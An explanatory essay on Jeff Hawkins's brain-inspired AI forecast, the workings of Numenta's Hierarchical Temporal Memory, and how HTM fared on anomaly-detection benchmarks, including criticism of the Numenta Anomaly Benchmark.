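# Numenta and Hierarchical Temporal Memory as a test of Jeff Hawkins's forecast of brain-inspired AI

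## What Hawkins forecast and why he founded Numenta

Numenta is a Californian company that set out in 2005 to build intelligent machines based on the principles of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Its technology is called Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM). The idea came from Jeff Hawkins, an electrical engineer who had designed the PalmPilot handheld organiser and the Treo smartphone and co-founded the companies behind them, Palm and Handspring. He presented his theory of the brain and a forecast of the machines that would follow from it in *On Intelligence* (2004), which he wrote with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee.

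### Neocortex and neural networks

The human neocortex is a sheet about two millimetres thick and, stretched flat, about the size of a large dinner napkin. It has six layers and contains roughly thirty billion nerve cells, or neurons. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses across junctions called synapses, and memories form when synapses appear or change in strength. Different patches of the sheet deal with sight, hearing, touch, language and movement. These patches form a hierarchy in which low regions receive raw input from the senses and pass results up to regions that respond to more abstract things, such as a particular face. Even more connections carry signals down than up.

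An artificial neural network is a computer program loosely based on this picture. It consists of rows of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous row by weights, adds the results, and uses the sum to produce a number that it passes on. The weights determine what the network does, and a procedure called back propagation sets them. The procedure takes an example, such as a picture of a cat, and compares the network's output with the right answer. It then works backward from the output row to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error E. To reduce the error, it changes each weight w slightly, replacing it with w − η·∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size. After many examples, the network can often classify pictures that it wasn't trained on. Deep learning is this kind of training in networks with many rows. When Hawkins studied the field in the 1980s,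 networks usually had three.

### The memory-prediction framework

Hawkins called his theory the memory-prediction framework. It starts from a 1978 paper by Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, who pointed out that the cortex looks nearly the same everywhere and proposed that every region performs the same basic operation. On this view, a region is visual because of what it connects to. Hawkins found support in the cortex's flexibility. When surgeons rerouted the optic signals of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound, the animals developed working visual pathways there. People blind from birth use "visual" cortex to read braille. Hawkins concluded that whoever finds the one algorithm can attach it to any sense, including radar or a continent-wide grid of weather stations.

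Hawkins described the algorithm as a form of memory that stores sequences of patterns, recalls a whole pattern from a fragment, keeps what stays constant while details vary, and arranges all this in a hierarchy. A melody shows how this memory allows prediction. People recognise a tune in any key, so they must remember the intervals between notes rather than the notes themselves. To anticipate the next note, the cortex has to combine the stored interval with the last note heard. If the next interval is a major third and the last note was C, the next will be E.

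Hawkins held that every region of the cortex makes such predictions all the time, mostly outside awareness. In his account, predictions flow down the hierarchy and meet the input coming up. The scene feels familiar when the two match, but a mismatch travels up the hierarchy and draws attention. In his example, somebody moves the knob on a front door by an inch while the owner is out. The owner notices at once on returning, despite never having memorised a list of the door's properties.

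Hawkins backed the emphasis on memory with an argument about timing. A neuron takes about five milliseconds to fire and reset, and a person can tell whether a photograph contains a cat in half a second, so the longest chain of neurons involved is about a hundred neurons long. Hawkins argued that no computer could solve the problem in a hundred steps, however many processors it had, so the brain must retrieve answers instead of computing them. This argument works well enough against long serial programs but is much weaker against neural networks, because a trained network also sends a picture through a short chain of layers, with all the units in a layer working in parallel. Hawkins did not explain why a few dozen layers would be too few.

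Little of this was new. Hawkins credited earlier writers on prediction and feedback, among them Stephen Grossberg, Rajesh Rao and David Mumford, and claimed only to have combined existing ideas. He also listed eleven predictions for neuroscientists to test, the first being that every area of the cortex contains cells that become active before an expected event. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher building his own system, Novamente, found the core of the theory hard to disagree with. But in *On Biological and Digital Intelligence* (2004), he complained that Hawkins had left things out, such as how a brain chooses which of the many possible predictions to make.

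### The forecast, claim by claim

According to the book's subtitle, a new understanding of the brain will lead to "Truly Intelligent Machines." This forecast combines several claims, some of which could prove true even if others don't.

Hawkins's most basic claim is that prediction is central to intelligence. He called it "the primary function of the neocortex, and the foundation of intelligence". This is partly a definition, and one that is hard to check. He held that understanding happens inside the head and does not require behaviour, since a person lying silent in the dark can still be intelligent. He sided with the philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese Room thought experiment features a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding them. By that standard, no performance, however good, proves that a machine is intelligent. But Hawkins's view also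 includes the testable claim that a system which learns to predict rich input should thereby acquire a model of its world, and with it the ability to draw analogies and solve new problems.

Hawkins wrote that engineers would have to base intelligent machines on the neocortex: "No other road will get us there." He proposed attaching a set of senses to a hierarchical memory that works on cortical principles, then training it much as people teach children, without hand-written rules or databases of facts. The machine would not have to copy a brain cell by cell, and it could leave out emotions, a body and most of the older brain.

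Hawkins knew the standard objection that machines need not copy biology, since aircraft fly without flapping their wings and wheels outrun legs. He replied, as Searle had, that matching the brain's output is not enough because intelligence is an internal property. This reply persuades only readers who already accept that definition. Goertzel raised a more practical objection. He agreed that one could abstract principles from the brain, but suspected that the brain's algorithms suit neurons so closely that efficient software would need quite different ones. If so, studying the neocortex might supply little beyond general ideas that people could also reach without neuroscience.

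The negative claim is that conventional AI and neural networks would fail. Hawkins thought that faster computers would not rescue AI programs, and that without an understanding of the brain simple neural networks would be "no more successful at creating intelligent machines than computer programs have been". He had three requirements for a brain-like model: it must handle input that changes over time, it must use feedback while running, and it must reflect the hierarchical structure of the cortex. The usual three-row network met none of them. (Back propagation did not count as feedback for him, because errors travel backward only during training.)

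The scope of this claim is open to dispute. Hawkins and Blakeslee acknowledge that some researchers were studying other designs, so the claim can be read narrowly, as a criticism of only the small, static networks of the 1980s. In the epilogue, however, they call the frameworks underlying AI and neural networks the wrong ones for building intelligent machines. The broader reading seems fairer, because Hawkins flatly ruled out other approaches.

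On dates he was more careful. He described himself as "hesitant to predict" when the age of intelligent machines would arrive, and named no year for a machine with human-level intelligence. What he did offer was a handful of looser expectations:

| Expectation in 2004 | Horizon | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful prototypes and cortical simulations | A few years | "May", if enough people work on the problem |
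| Intelligent machines among the hottest areas of technology and science | Ten years | "I hope" |
| Founding of the "Intels and Microsofts" of an industry built on hierarchical memories | Ten years | Flat statement |
| Intelligent machines become fact | Within the twenty-first century | Flat statement |
| A machine that understands language as well as people do | Possibly many years | No date |
| Androids like those in *Star Wars* | Not for "a very long time" | No date |

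The ten-year predictions came due around 2014. The only unhedged one concerns companies and specifies the technology, so a boom in another kind of AI would not fulfill it. Hawkins also described informally polling audiences at neuroscience conferences on how long a working theory of the cortex would take. About half usually answered ten to fifty years, or within their lifetime, and most of the rest said longer; Hawkins sided with the optimists.

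Hawkins's forecasts about applications are the easiest to check. In the near term, he named speech recognition that understands meaning, vision systems that can describe a natural scene or distinguish a visitor with a gift from a burglar with a crowbar, and cars that drive safely in all kinds of traffic. He hedged here too: "I am not saying we will definitely build smart cars". In the longer term, he imagined machines that forecast weather, anticipate power grid failures, work out how proteins fold, and think about mathematics in many dimensions. He expected it to be far easier to build machines that surpass people in physics and mathematics than to build a walking, talking robot.

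Hawkins doubted that intelligent machines would interact with people in humanlike ways, because conversing like a human on every subject would require most of a human's experiences and emotions. He also thought they would be among the least dangerous technologies ever developed, since they would lack ambition and fear unless somebody designed these in. Goertzel objected that Hawkins had ignored the possibility of an AI that rewrites its own code and grows steadily more capable.

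Hawkins expected all the applications to come from cortex-like memory. If another technology delivered them, he would have correctly forecast what machines could do but not the method that made it possible.

### The founding of Numenta

Hawkins had tried for years to do this work at other institutions. In 1980, while an engineer at Intel, he wrote to its chairman, Gordon Moore, to propose a research group on the brain. Intel's chief scientist, Ted Hoff, replied that nobody would work out how the brain functions in the foreseeable future. MIT, whose AI researchers saw no need to study brains, rejected his application in 1981. He entered a biophysics programme at Berkeley in 1986 and read theories of intelligence there, but he made his career in mobile computing. He came to think that people in business forgive a failed idea more readily than academics do, and that success in industry would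 pay for the science. In 2002 he opened the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, a non-profit centre for theories of the neocortex.

Hawkins co-founded Numenta to turn his theory into a product. He and Donna Dubinsky, who had run both Palm and Handspring, announced the company on 24 March 2005, with Dubinsky as chief executive. The third founder, Dileep George, a doctoral student at Stanford, became principal engineer. He had worked with Hawkins since 2003 on a mathematical and software version of the theory. Hawkins remained chief technology officer of palmOne, the successor to Palm and Handspring, as Michael Singer reported in *Palm/Handspring Creators Venture Into The Brain* (2005). The founders, board members and close associates funded Numenta. The company planned to sell software tools and support, license its intellectual property, and build a community of outside developers around HTM,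 rather than write applications itself.

The launch statements were bolder than the book about targets but vaguer about timing, and they gave no deadline. Hawkins said Numenta could attack problems that had no other known solution, "such as general machine vision, language understanding, and robotics". Including robotics was slightly surprising, since a year earlier he had counted traditional robotics among the technologies that improve slowly. Dubinsky called the vision large and long-term and warned that commercial products might take several years, according to Vision Systems Design's *Numenta formed by Jeff Hawkins to apply neuroscience research to computing problems* (2005).

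### Later versions of the forecast

By 2014 the book's ten years had passed, and Hawkins still described the goal as ahead of him. He told The Register, in *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014), that Numenta's mission was to be "a catalyst for machine intelligence", and that he wanted to bring about such machines much sooner than they would otherwise arrive. This sounds more modest than the claim that there is only one way to build them, because a catalyst speeds up something that would happen anyway. But he may have meant only that someone else would eventually have worked out how the cortex works.

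Hawkins gave a firmer date in 2019, in an interview on Lex Fridman's AI podcast. He thought people could build machines with human-like intelligence in less than twenty years, or before about 2039, if AI researchers took up his account of the brain. It is hard to call this a postponement, because the 2004 book had no date for the same milestone. Because the forecast was conditional, it would not strictly have failed if the field ignored him and the date passed.

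In the same interview he said that real neurons predict over time, that artificial networks have nothing comparable, and that he doubted anyone could build intelligence without it. He was wrong about what artificial networks can do, because recurrent networks such as LSTM (long short-term memory), which carry information from one moment to the next, had been learning sequences since the 1990s. He was probably thinking of the mechanism inside a single neuron, which does differ between brains and artificial networks.

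His theory of the cortex changed more than his forecast did. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he proposed that the neocortex consists of many thousands of columns that each build their own models of objects and concepts, rather than a single learning system, according to the Computer History Museum's biography, *Jeff Hawkins*. His view of mainstream AI did not change; one chapter of the book is titled "Why There Is No 'I' in AI". After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hawkins said in a Numenta interview that he was not against "more limited forms of AI, such as ChatGPT", as quoted by a participant in the forum thread *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*.

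As of 2025 Hawkins was leading the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit, open-source effort that grew out of Numenta. The Computer History Museum, which made him a fellow in 2026 for his handheld computers, says the project aims to apply his theories to create "truly intelligent AI". That phrase is close to the subtitle of his 2004 book, and the museum gives no date for achieving the goal.

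## How Hierarchical Temporal Memory works

Numenta has used the name Hierarchical Temporal Memory for two quite different technologies. Both store patterns and the order in which they occur, as the memory-prediction framework requires. The first, which Numenta worked on until about 2010, is a model that calculates with probabilities. The cortical learning algorithms, which replaced it, simulate neurons that are either on or off.

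### The first generation

Dileep George developed the mathematics of the first generation of HTM and wrote his Stanford thesis, *How the brain might work* (2008), on this kind of hierarchical model. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (George and Hawkins, 2009) is the fullest published account. The model is a tree of identical units called nodes. In a vision system, each bottom node receives a small patch of the image, each higher node combines the output of several nodes below it, and the top node covers the whole image.

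A node stores patterns that occur in its input and records how often each one follows another. It then groups patterns that tend to occur close together in time. Each group forms a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for every step from one state to the next. Suppose a vertical line drifts across a patch of the image. It makes a different pattern at every position, but these patterns follow one another, so the node puts them in one group. It sends the node above the pattern's group instead of the exact pattern, so that node receives much the same signal wherever the line is.

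During recognition, each node sends its parent a degree of belief in each of its groups. Each of the parent's patterns is a combination of its children's groups, and the parent scores it by multiplying the children's beliefs in those groups. If one child gives 0.8 to "vertical line" and another gives 0.5 to "corner", their combination scores 0.4. The parent adjusts these scores based on what it received earlier, then sends its own beliefs up the tree. Parents also send beliefs down to their children, so the interpretation of the whole image can clarify an ambiguous detail. George and Hawkins used this downward flow to simulate an illusion in which people see the edges of a shape where the picture has none.

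They also matched each step of the calculation to a layer of the cortex. Some of these matches had little support. For example, they proposed that a loop through the thalamus, a structure beneath the cortex, handles the timing of sequences, but they found no evidence that anyone had recorded from the cells involved.

Numenta's 2007 software recognised an object from a single snapshot, looked back just one step when learning sequences, and needed too much memory to scale up well. George and Hawkins's equations did use the history of the input for recognition, but Numenta went back to the biology of the neocortex for a new design. It published the design in a November 2010 white paper, later revised as *Hierarchical Temporal Memory including HTM Cortical Learning Algorithms* (2011). The new algorithms dropped the explicit probabilities and relied on a different way of representing information.

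### Sparse distributed representations

At any moment, only a small share of the neurons in the cortex are very active. HTM imitates this with sparse distributed representations (SDRs), long rows of bits of which only a few are active (set to 1). A typical SDR has n = 2,048 bits, with w = 40 of them active. *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) works out the mathematics of SDRs, drawing on Pentti Kanerva's earlier research on sparse memories.

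The number of possible codes is the number of ways to choose 40 bits out of 2,048:

C(n, w) = n! / (w! (n − w)!) ≈ 2.4 × 10^84

That is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, so a system will not run out of codes. The similarity of two codes x and y is their overlap, the number of positions where both have a 1:

overlap(x, y) = Σ x(i)·y(i)

Two random codes share w²/n = 1,600/2,048 bits on average, or about 0.8 of a bit. To find the chance that they share exactly b bits, count the ways to pick b of the 40 active bits in x and to place the other 40 − b among the 2,008 inactive ones, then divide by the number of all codes. Adding this up from a threshold θ to w gives the chance of a false match:

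P(overlap ≥ θ) = Σ C(w, b)·C(n − w, w − b) / C(n, w), for b = θ to w

For θ = 20, the result is about 2.5 × 10^-26. A system can therefore treat any two codes that share 20 bits as the same, and noise can corrupt half of the active bits without preventing recognition. This only works with large codes. Ahmad and Hawkins put the chance of a false match at one in 14,587 for a code with 4 active bits out of 1,024 and a threshold of 2, which also tolerates 50% noise.

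A single row of bits can also hold several codes at once if the system switches on every bit that is active in any of them. Ten codes together fill about 18% of the 2,048 bits. Every code in the set has all 40 of its bits switched on, while the chance of this for a random code is about 0.18^40, or 10^-30. HTM uses this method to keep several predictions open without mixing them up. Adding codes makes false matches more likely, which limits how many a row can usefully hold. With 80 codes, about 80% of the bits are on, and the chance of a false match is roughly one in 10,000.

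All of these figures assume random codes, but HTM's codes should not be random, because related inputs are supposed to share bits. The mathematics therefore shows that HTM will rarely confuse unrelated inputs, but not whether the codes for related inputs overlap by the right amount.

### From data to active columns

The overlap between related inputs depends first on the encoder, the program that turns raw data into bits. For a number, the encoder switches on a block of neighbouring bits whose position depends on the value. If the block is 21 bits long and moves one place per unit, the codes for 50 and 52 share 19 bits, while those for 50 and 80 share none. Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*, predicted demand for New York taxis by encoding the passenger count, the time of day and the day of the week. They represented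 each arbitrary symbol, such as a letter, with 40 randomly chosen bits. People design the encoders, so how HTM measures similarity depends partly on a programmer's choices rather than on learning.

Next comes the spatial pooler, which turns the encoded input into a sparse set of active columns. A column is a group of cells that all receive the same input. (These columns are much smaller than those in Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains*.) In the standard set-up there are 2,048 columns of 32 cells, which makes 65,536 cells in total. Each column has synapses to its own subset of the input bits, and the spatial pooler gives column j the score

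o(j) = b(j)·Σ s(j, i)·x(i)

where x(i) is 1 if input bit i is on, s(j, i) is 1 if the column has a connected synapse to that bit, and b(j) is a boosting factor. The 2% of columns with the highest scores become active, which here means 40. The others stay off. The number of active columns hardly depends on how many input bits are on. In an example from Numenta, a region with 10,000 columns has about 200 active ones whether 5,000 or 9,000 of its 20,000 input bits are on.

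The spatial pooler can learn as it runs. A winning column strengthens its synapses to input bits that are on and weakens the rest, so it comes to specialise in a recurring combination of bits. The boosting factor rises for columns that seldom win, so that none go unused. Cui and colleagues turned this learning off in their experiments because they were studying sequences.

### Cells that predict

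The active columns represent only the current input, and the temporal memory (the white paper's "temporal pooler") adds what came before. It is based on a feature of real neurons that ordinary neural networks leave out. Most of a neuron's synapses sit far from the cell body on branches called dendrites, where a single synapse has hardly any effect. But when eight to twenty neighbouring synapses are active together, they trigger a local pulse that brings the neuron closer to firing, usually without making it fire. In *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (2015), Hawkins and Ahmad proposed that this state is a prediction, because the active synapses have detected a pattern that usually comes before the neuron fires.

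An HTM cell has up to 128 dendritic segments, each with its own synapses from other cells in the layer. A segment can detect a pattern with synapses from only some of the pattern's cells. According to Hawkins and Ahmad, when 2,000 of 200,000 cells are active, a segment that has 20 synapses and responds when at least 10 of them are active has a probability of only about 1.6 × 10^-15 of responding to an unrelated random pattern.

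At each time step t, the temporal memory applies three rules. In the formulas, a(k, t) is 1 if cell k is active, and s(d, k) is 1 if segment d has a connected synapse from cell k.

The rule for prediction is that a cell c enters the predictive state if at least one of its segments d receives enough input from active cells:

π(c, t) = 1 if Σ s(d, k)·a(k, t) > θ for some segment d of c; otherwise 0

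Cui and colleagues used θ = 15.

The activation rule uses the predictions from the step before. W(t) is the set of 40 columns that the spatial pooler has just selected:

a(c, t) = 1 if c's column is in W(t), and either π(c, t − 1) = 1 or no cell in that column was predictive at t − 1; otherwise 0

If a winning column contains predictive cells, only those cells become active; otherwise, all 32 cells in the column do. This rule is based on the biological idea that a neuron already close to firing will fire first and suppress its neighbours.

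The learning rule changes a number between 0 and 1 that each potential synapse has, called its permanence. A synapse counts as connected, with a weight of 1, when its permanence is above 0.5. Below that its weight is 0. When a cell has correctly predicted its own activity, the segment responsible changes its permanences ρ(d, k) as follows:

Δρ(d, k) = p⁺·a(k, t − 1) − p⁻·(1 − a(k, t − 1))

Synapses from cells that were active a moment earlier gain p⁺, and the segment's other synapses lose p⁻. If nothing predicted a winning column, the temporal memory picks the cell whose segment came closest to matching and trains that segment. If no segment matches at all, it grows a new one on a little-used cell, with synapses from some of the cells that were just active. When a segment predicts wrongly, its synapses lose a much smaller amount.

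Cui and colleagues gave new synapses a permanence of 0.21 and set p⁺, the increase from each reinforcement, to 0.1. A new synapse therefore has no effect until its third reinforcement, which raises its permanence to 0.51. A single accidental pairing leaves a trace but does not change what the network predicts.

### Two sequences that share a middle

In the sequences ABCD and XBCY, the letter after C depends on the letter two steps before C. A network learning both sequences could not predict whether D or Y follows C if it represented C the same way in each.

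Before learning, the network predicts none of the letters, so each one activates every cell in its 40 columns, or 40 × 32 = 1,280 cells. As the sequences repeat, the learning rule selects one cell in each of B's columns to represent "B after A", and usually a different one to represent "B after X". This gives two sets of 40 cells, B′ and B″. The network then learns C′ in the context of B′, and C′ leads to D. In the same way, B″ leads to C″, which leads to Y.

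C′ and C″ lie in the same 40 columns because the input is the same letter. If the choice of cells is random, they will share only 40/32 = 1.25 cells on average. A segment that has learned to detect C′ needs more than 15 active synapses, so C″ will not activate it. The network keeps track of whether the first letter was A or X only through which cells are active for the current letter.

After training, the network behaves like this:

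| Letters received | Active cells | Prediction for the next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, unpredicted | 1,280 | B′ |
| A, B | 40 (B′) | C′ |
| A, B, C | 40 (C′) | D |
| X, B, C | 40 (C″) | Y |
| B, with nothing before it | 1,280 | C′ and C″ |
| B, C, with nothing before them | About 80 (C′ and C″) | D and Y |
| A, B, C, then Y | 1,280 | None learned |

When the context is missing, the network maintains both possibilities until an input rules one out. An unexpected letter produces a burst of activity, and Numenta's anomaly detectors use such failed predictions to identify anomalies.

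With 32 cells in each of 40 columns, a letter can have 32^40 representations, or about 10^60. The practical limit is the number of transitions the synapses can store, which Hawkins and Ahmad estimated at about 320,000 for a network of this general kind in which each cell recognises 200 patterns. The network stores only individual transitions and does not represent a sequence as a whole or its length.

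Hawkins and Ahmad tested the mechanism on a stream that mixed random elements with six-letter sequences such as XABCDE and YABCFG. Because of the random elements, no system could predict more than 50% of the stream correctly on average. The network reached that ceiling after about 2,500 elements. A version with only one cell per column, which cannot represent context, reached about 33%. This is good evidence that the extra cells represent context as the theory says, at least on artificial data. Disabling up to 40% of the network's cells barely reduced its accuracy, as the mathematics of SDRs suggests.

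The weakness is that the network passes context only from one step to the next. If a random symbol replaces the B in ABCD, the network fails to predict the C, all 1,280 cells in C's columns become active, and the network again predicts both D and Y. Cui and colleagues confirmed this sensitivity to noise in their experiments and listed it among HTM's limitations.

### How this differs from deep learning

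HTM's temporal memory has no overall error of the kind that back propagation works to reduce. A synapse changes according to what happened on its own segment and in the two cells that it joins, which is closer to what a real synapse could do. (This resembles a principle that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, by which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together.)

HTM also learns in one pass. It updates itself with each new input and then discards that input, whereas engineers usually train deep networks by going through a stored dataset many times. A transition still has to recur several times before HTM predicts it, but HTM can start adapting as soon as the data change, without retraining.

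These are real differences, though Hawkins and Ahmad overstated them. In a table comparing HTM with LSTM, they gave LSTM a "No" for both continuous learning and multiple simultaneous predictions. Yet in their work with Cui, they ran a version of LSTM that updated its weights after every input, and they acknowledged that some recurrent networks can produce a range of predictions with probabilities.

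Cui and colleagues combined HTM with conventional training to forecast taxi demand. HTM alone learned the sequences, and a single-layer neural network, which learned by reducing its prediction error, turned the active cells into a forecast.

Because the network has no overall error to reduce, an update is not guaranteed to make its predictions more accurate overall. Cui and colleagues wrote that they had not derived their learning rule from any quantity to be minimised, and that other rules might work equally well or better. The problem would probably be worse in a stack of several regions, because a purely local rule gives a lower region no information about which patterns a higher one needs. Back propagation, by contrast, can adjust the bottom layer of a deep network to suit a task at the top.

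### The missing hierarchy

That problem did not arise in Numenta's published sequence model, because the model had only one region. Cui and colleagues also ignored feedback connections. Hawkins and Ahmad suggested that feedback from a higher region could reach a third set of dendrites and put the cells for a whole sequence, such as B′, C′ and D, into the predictive state at once, but they left these synapses out of their simulation. Numenta compared the model's single region to just one of the six layers in a cortical region.

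George and Hawkins's 2009 model met all three of Hawkins's 2004 requirements for a brain-like model (time, feedback and hierarchy), at least in its equations. The second generation modeled individual neurons much more faithfully and was better at remembering context, but the published version met only the time requirement and, despite its name, had no hierarchy.

Numenta's white paper still described a hierarchy as the goal, and listed attention, feedback between regions, precise timing and behaviour as parts of the theory that the company had yet to implement. Numenta expected them to fit into the existing framework. Cui and colleagues hoped that higher regions that changed more slowly would make HTM less sensitive to a wrong symbol in a sequence. They had tested HTM only on simple streams of numbers and symbols, and did not yet know whether it could handle speech or video.

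The white paper argued that a single region could still be useful for simpler problems, such as predicting where a visitor to a website will click next. In late 2010 Numenta paused its work on computer vision to concentrate on such problems.

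## Grok and the benchmark results of HTM

Numenta's products after 2010 dealt mostly with streams of numbers, such as the load on a server from one minute to the next. In 2013 the company released its HTM software as an open-source project, NuPIC (Numenta Platform for Intelligent Computing). In 2014 it launched Grok, a commercial product that monitored servers in Amazon's cloud and warned their operators of unusual behaviour. (xAI's chatbot of the same name is unrelated.) Numenta ran Grok only until 2015, when it licensed the product to another company, Avik Partners.

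Anomaly detection suits HTM because HTM learns as it runs, while servers change with every software update and nobody has time to label examples of every possible fault. Numenta also applied the method to the stock market. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (Ahmad and Purdy, 2016) describes a live application that followed share prices, trading volumes and Twitter activity for many companies. In February 2016, it flagged a burst of tweets about a dividend cut well before the market opened and the share price dropped sharply. Numenta picked this example, so it does not show how often the alarms were useful.

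### From prediction error to alarm

HTM predicts which bits of its sparse code will be active next, but it does not output an anomaly score. Ahmad and Purdy added two steps. The first measures how much of the current input HTM failed to predict:

s(t) = 1 − (number of active bits that HTM predicted) / (number of active bits)

If HTM predicted 30 of 40 active bits, the score is 0.25. When HTM has two predictions open at once, either outcome scores 0.

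This raw score works poorly on noisy data. The response time of a busy website, for example, jumps now and then for no important reason, and every jump would set off an alarm. The second step therefore asks whether HTM is making more errors than usual for this particular stream. It keeps the last 8,000 raw scores and calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then compares them with m, the mean of the last ten scores:

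L(t) = 1 − Q((m − μ)/σ)

Q(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. The system raises an alarm when the anomaly likelihood, L, reaches 0.99999, which happens when m is about 4.3 standard deviations above μ.

Suppose the raw score is usually about 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. One completely unpredicted input among the last ten raises m to 0.19, which is less than one standard deviation above normal. Five raise it to 0.55, which is 4.5 standard deviations above normal, and set off the alarm. On a stream that HTM normally predicts almost perfectly, σ is so small that a single unpredicted input is enough to set it off.

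To monitor several streams together, the system smooths their values of Q over time, so that problems need not coincide exactly, and then multiplies them. In an example with two measurements related to Comcast shares, neither was unusual enough to trigger an alarm alone, but together they were. Combining streams this way can also produce more false alarms. Without the smoothing, the product of two independent probabilities falls below 0.00001 by chance about twelve times as often as a single probability does.

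Ahmad and Purdy pointed out that the likelihood step would work with any method that outputs an anomaly score. A good result for HTM could therefore come from its predictions, the statistics applied to them, or both. Their paper reports no score for a simpler predictor with the same statistics.

### The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark

Numenta published its own test, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015). NAB contains 58 data files with 365,551 data points in total. Most of the files hold real measurements, including server loads, the temperature of an industrial machine and the volume of social media chatter. A few are artificial, and several contain no anomalies. People labelled the anomalies by hand, following written rules.

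A detector has to process each file in order, without looking ahead, and the first 15% of each file does not count towards its score. Around every labelled anomaly, NAB places a window. The windows in a file together cover 10% of its length, so a file with 4,000 points and two anomalies has two windows of 200 points each. Only the first alarm in a window counts, and it earns more the earlier it comes. Alarms outside the windows lose points. The value of an alarm at position y is

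f(y) = 2/(1 + e^(5y)) − 1

where y is negative inside the window, 0 at its right-hand end and positive after it. The value is close to 1 for an early alarm, 0 at the end of the window, and close to −1 for an alarm long after it. False alarms just after a window therefore cost less than those far away.

NAB then weights these values. In the standard profile, a correct alarm has a weight of 1 and a false alarm 0.11. Lavin and Ahmad gave an example with one early alarm inside the window, worth 0.9999, and three false alarms, worth −1.0, −0.8093 and −1.0:

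0.9999 − 0.11 × (1.0 + 0.8093 + 1.0) = 0.69

A detector also loses points for each window it misses entirely. NAB adds up the scores for all files and rescales the total so that a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Of the two other scoring profiles, one deducts more points for false alarms and the other for missed anomalies.

HTM came first in all three profiles:

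| Detector (2015) | Standard | Fewer missed anomalies | Fewer false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTM | 64.7 | 69.3 | 56.5 |
| Twitter's detector | 47.1 | 53.5 | 33.6 |
| Etsy's Skyline | 35.7 | 44.5 | 27.1 |
| Random alarms | 16.8 | 25.9 | 5.8 |

Twitter's detector looks for outliers after removing regular cycles from the data, and Skyline, from the online marketplace Etsy, combines several simple statistical tests by vote. HTM flagged 387 points, fewer than Twitter's detector (612) or Skyline (1,161). In the machine temperature file, only HTM detected a subtle change in the pattern before a catastrophic failure. Skyline did better on a server whose load shifted permanently, because it adapted to the new level fastest.

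Lavin and Ahmad tuned each detector's alarm threshold to maximize its NAB score on the same data they then used to score it, which is why the random detector got 16.8 instead of roughly zero. All the scores are therefore probably too high as estimates of performance on new data, but the tuning does not explain HTM's lead, because every detector benefited from it. A bigger problem seems to be that Numenta selected the data and designed a scoring system that rewards early warning and adaptation, which it already considered HTM's strengths. It also compared HTM with only two serious rivals.

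In 2016 Ahmad and Purdy reported a slightly higher score of 65.3 for HTM and added two competitors that both scored below 18. A later list of published results, HyperAI's *Anomaly Detection On Numenta Anomaly*, includes a detector labelled ARIMA AD with a score of 65.0. ARIMA is a standard statistical method, decades older than HTM, that forecasts a series from its own recent values and forecast errors. If the scores are comparable, HTM's lead over the Twitter and Etsy tools is better evidence of those tools' weakness than of the value of imitating the neocortex.

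### Is the benchmark any good?

The harshest criticism of NAB came from Wu and Keogh, two computer scientists at the University of California, Riverside. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, they examined NAB along with test sets from Yahoo, NASA and others. They called a problem trivial if one line of basic code could solve it, for example by flagging every point where the value jumps by more than a fixed amount. They praised the diversity of Numenta's data but found that most of the series they looked at were trivial. They gave an exact count only for Yahoo's data, where one line solved 316 of 367 series.

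Wu and Keogh also disputed the labels. NAB's file on demand for New York taxis has five labelled anomalies: the city marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that stood out as clearly, including Independence Day, Labor Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict police officers over the death of Eric Garner. A detector that correctly flagged these unlabelled events would lose points. Wu and Keogh also attributed the marathon anomaly to the clocks changing on the same day. They concluded that researchers should abandon NAB and the other test sets in their study, and discount papers that relied mainly on them.

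Users of Numenta's forum discussed *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* in a thread of the same name. One argued that the one-line test was unfair to NAB, since the same line would have to work on all 58 series. This is a strong reply, because Wu and Keogh allowed themselves to choose the line and its numbers separately for each series, knowing where the anomalies were, whereas NAB requires one setting for every series. But it does not answer the complaint about labels. Another participant dismissed the paper at first, but decided that he had been too harsh after looking at the taxi data and exchanging emails with one of the paper's authors. The user who had defended NAB suggested that Numenta might add the critics' new data to its benchmark, but wondered whether anyone at Numenta was still interested.

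### Independent tests

Researchers outside Numenta have since tested HTM against a wider range of methods. *Experimental Comparison and Survey of Twelve Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Freeman, Merriman and colleagues, 2021) compared HTM Studio, a Numenta program that sets its parameters automatically, with eleven other methods. The researchers grouped their data, some of which came from NAB, by the kind of difficulty it posed: regular cycles, trends, sudden shifts in level, and missing values.

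HTM's ranking depended heavily on the scoring measure. Under a measure that balances false alarms against missed anomalies, HTM did significantly better than four other methods, including SARIMAX (a seasonal version of ARIMA), on data with shifts in level. This supports Numenta's claim that HTM adapts well. Under NAB's own scoring rule, however, HTM did significantly worse than one method on data with trends and three methods on data with missing values.

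One of those methods, Anomalous, divides a series into blocks and flags the first point of any block that looks odd. Its alarms therefore tend to come early, and Freeman and colleagues suspected that NAB gives early alarms so much credit that it can outweigh many false ones. HTM's poor result on NAB may partly reflect this flaw in Numenta's scoring rule.

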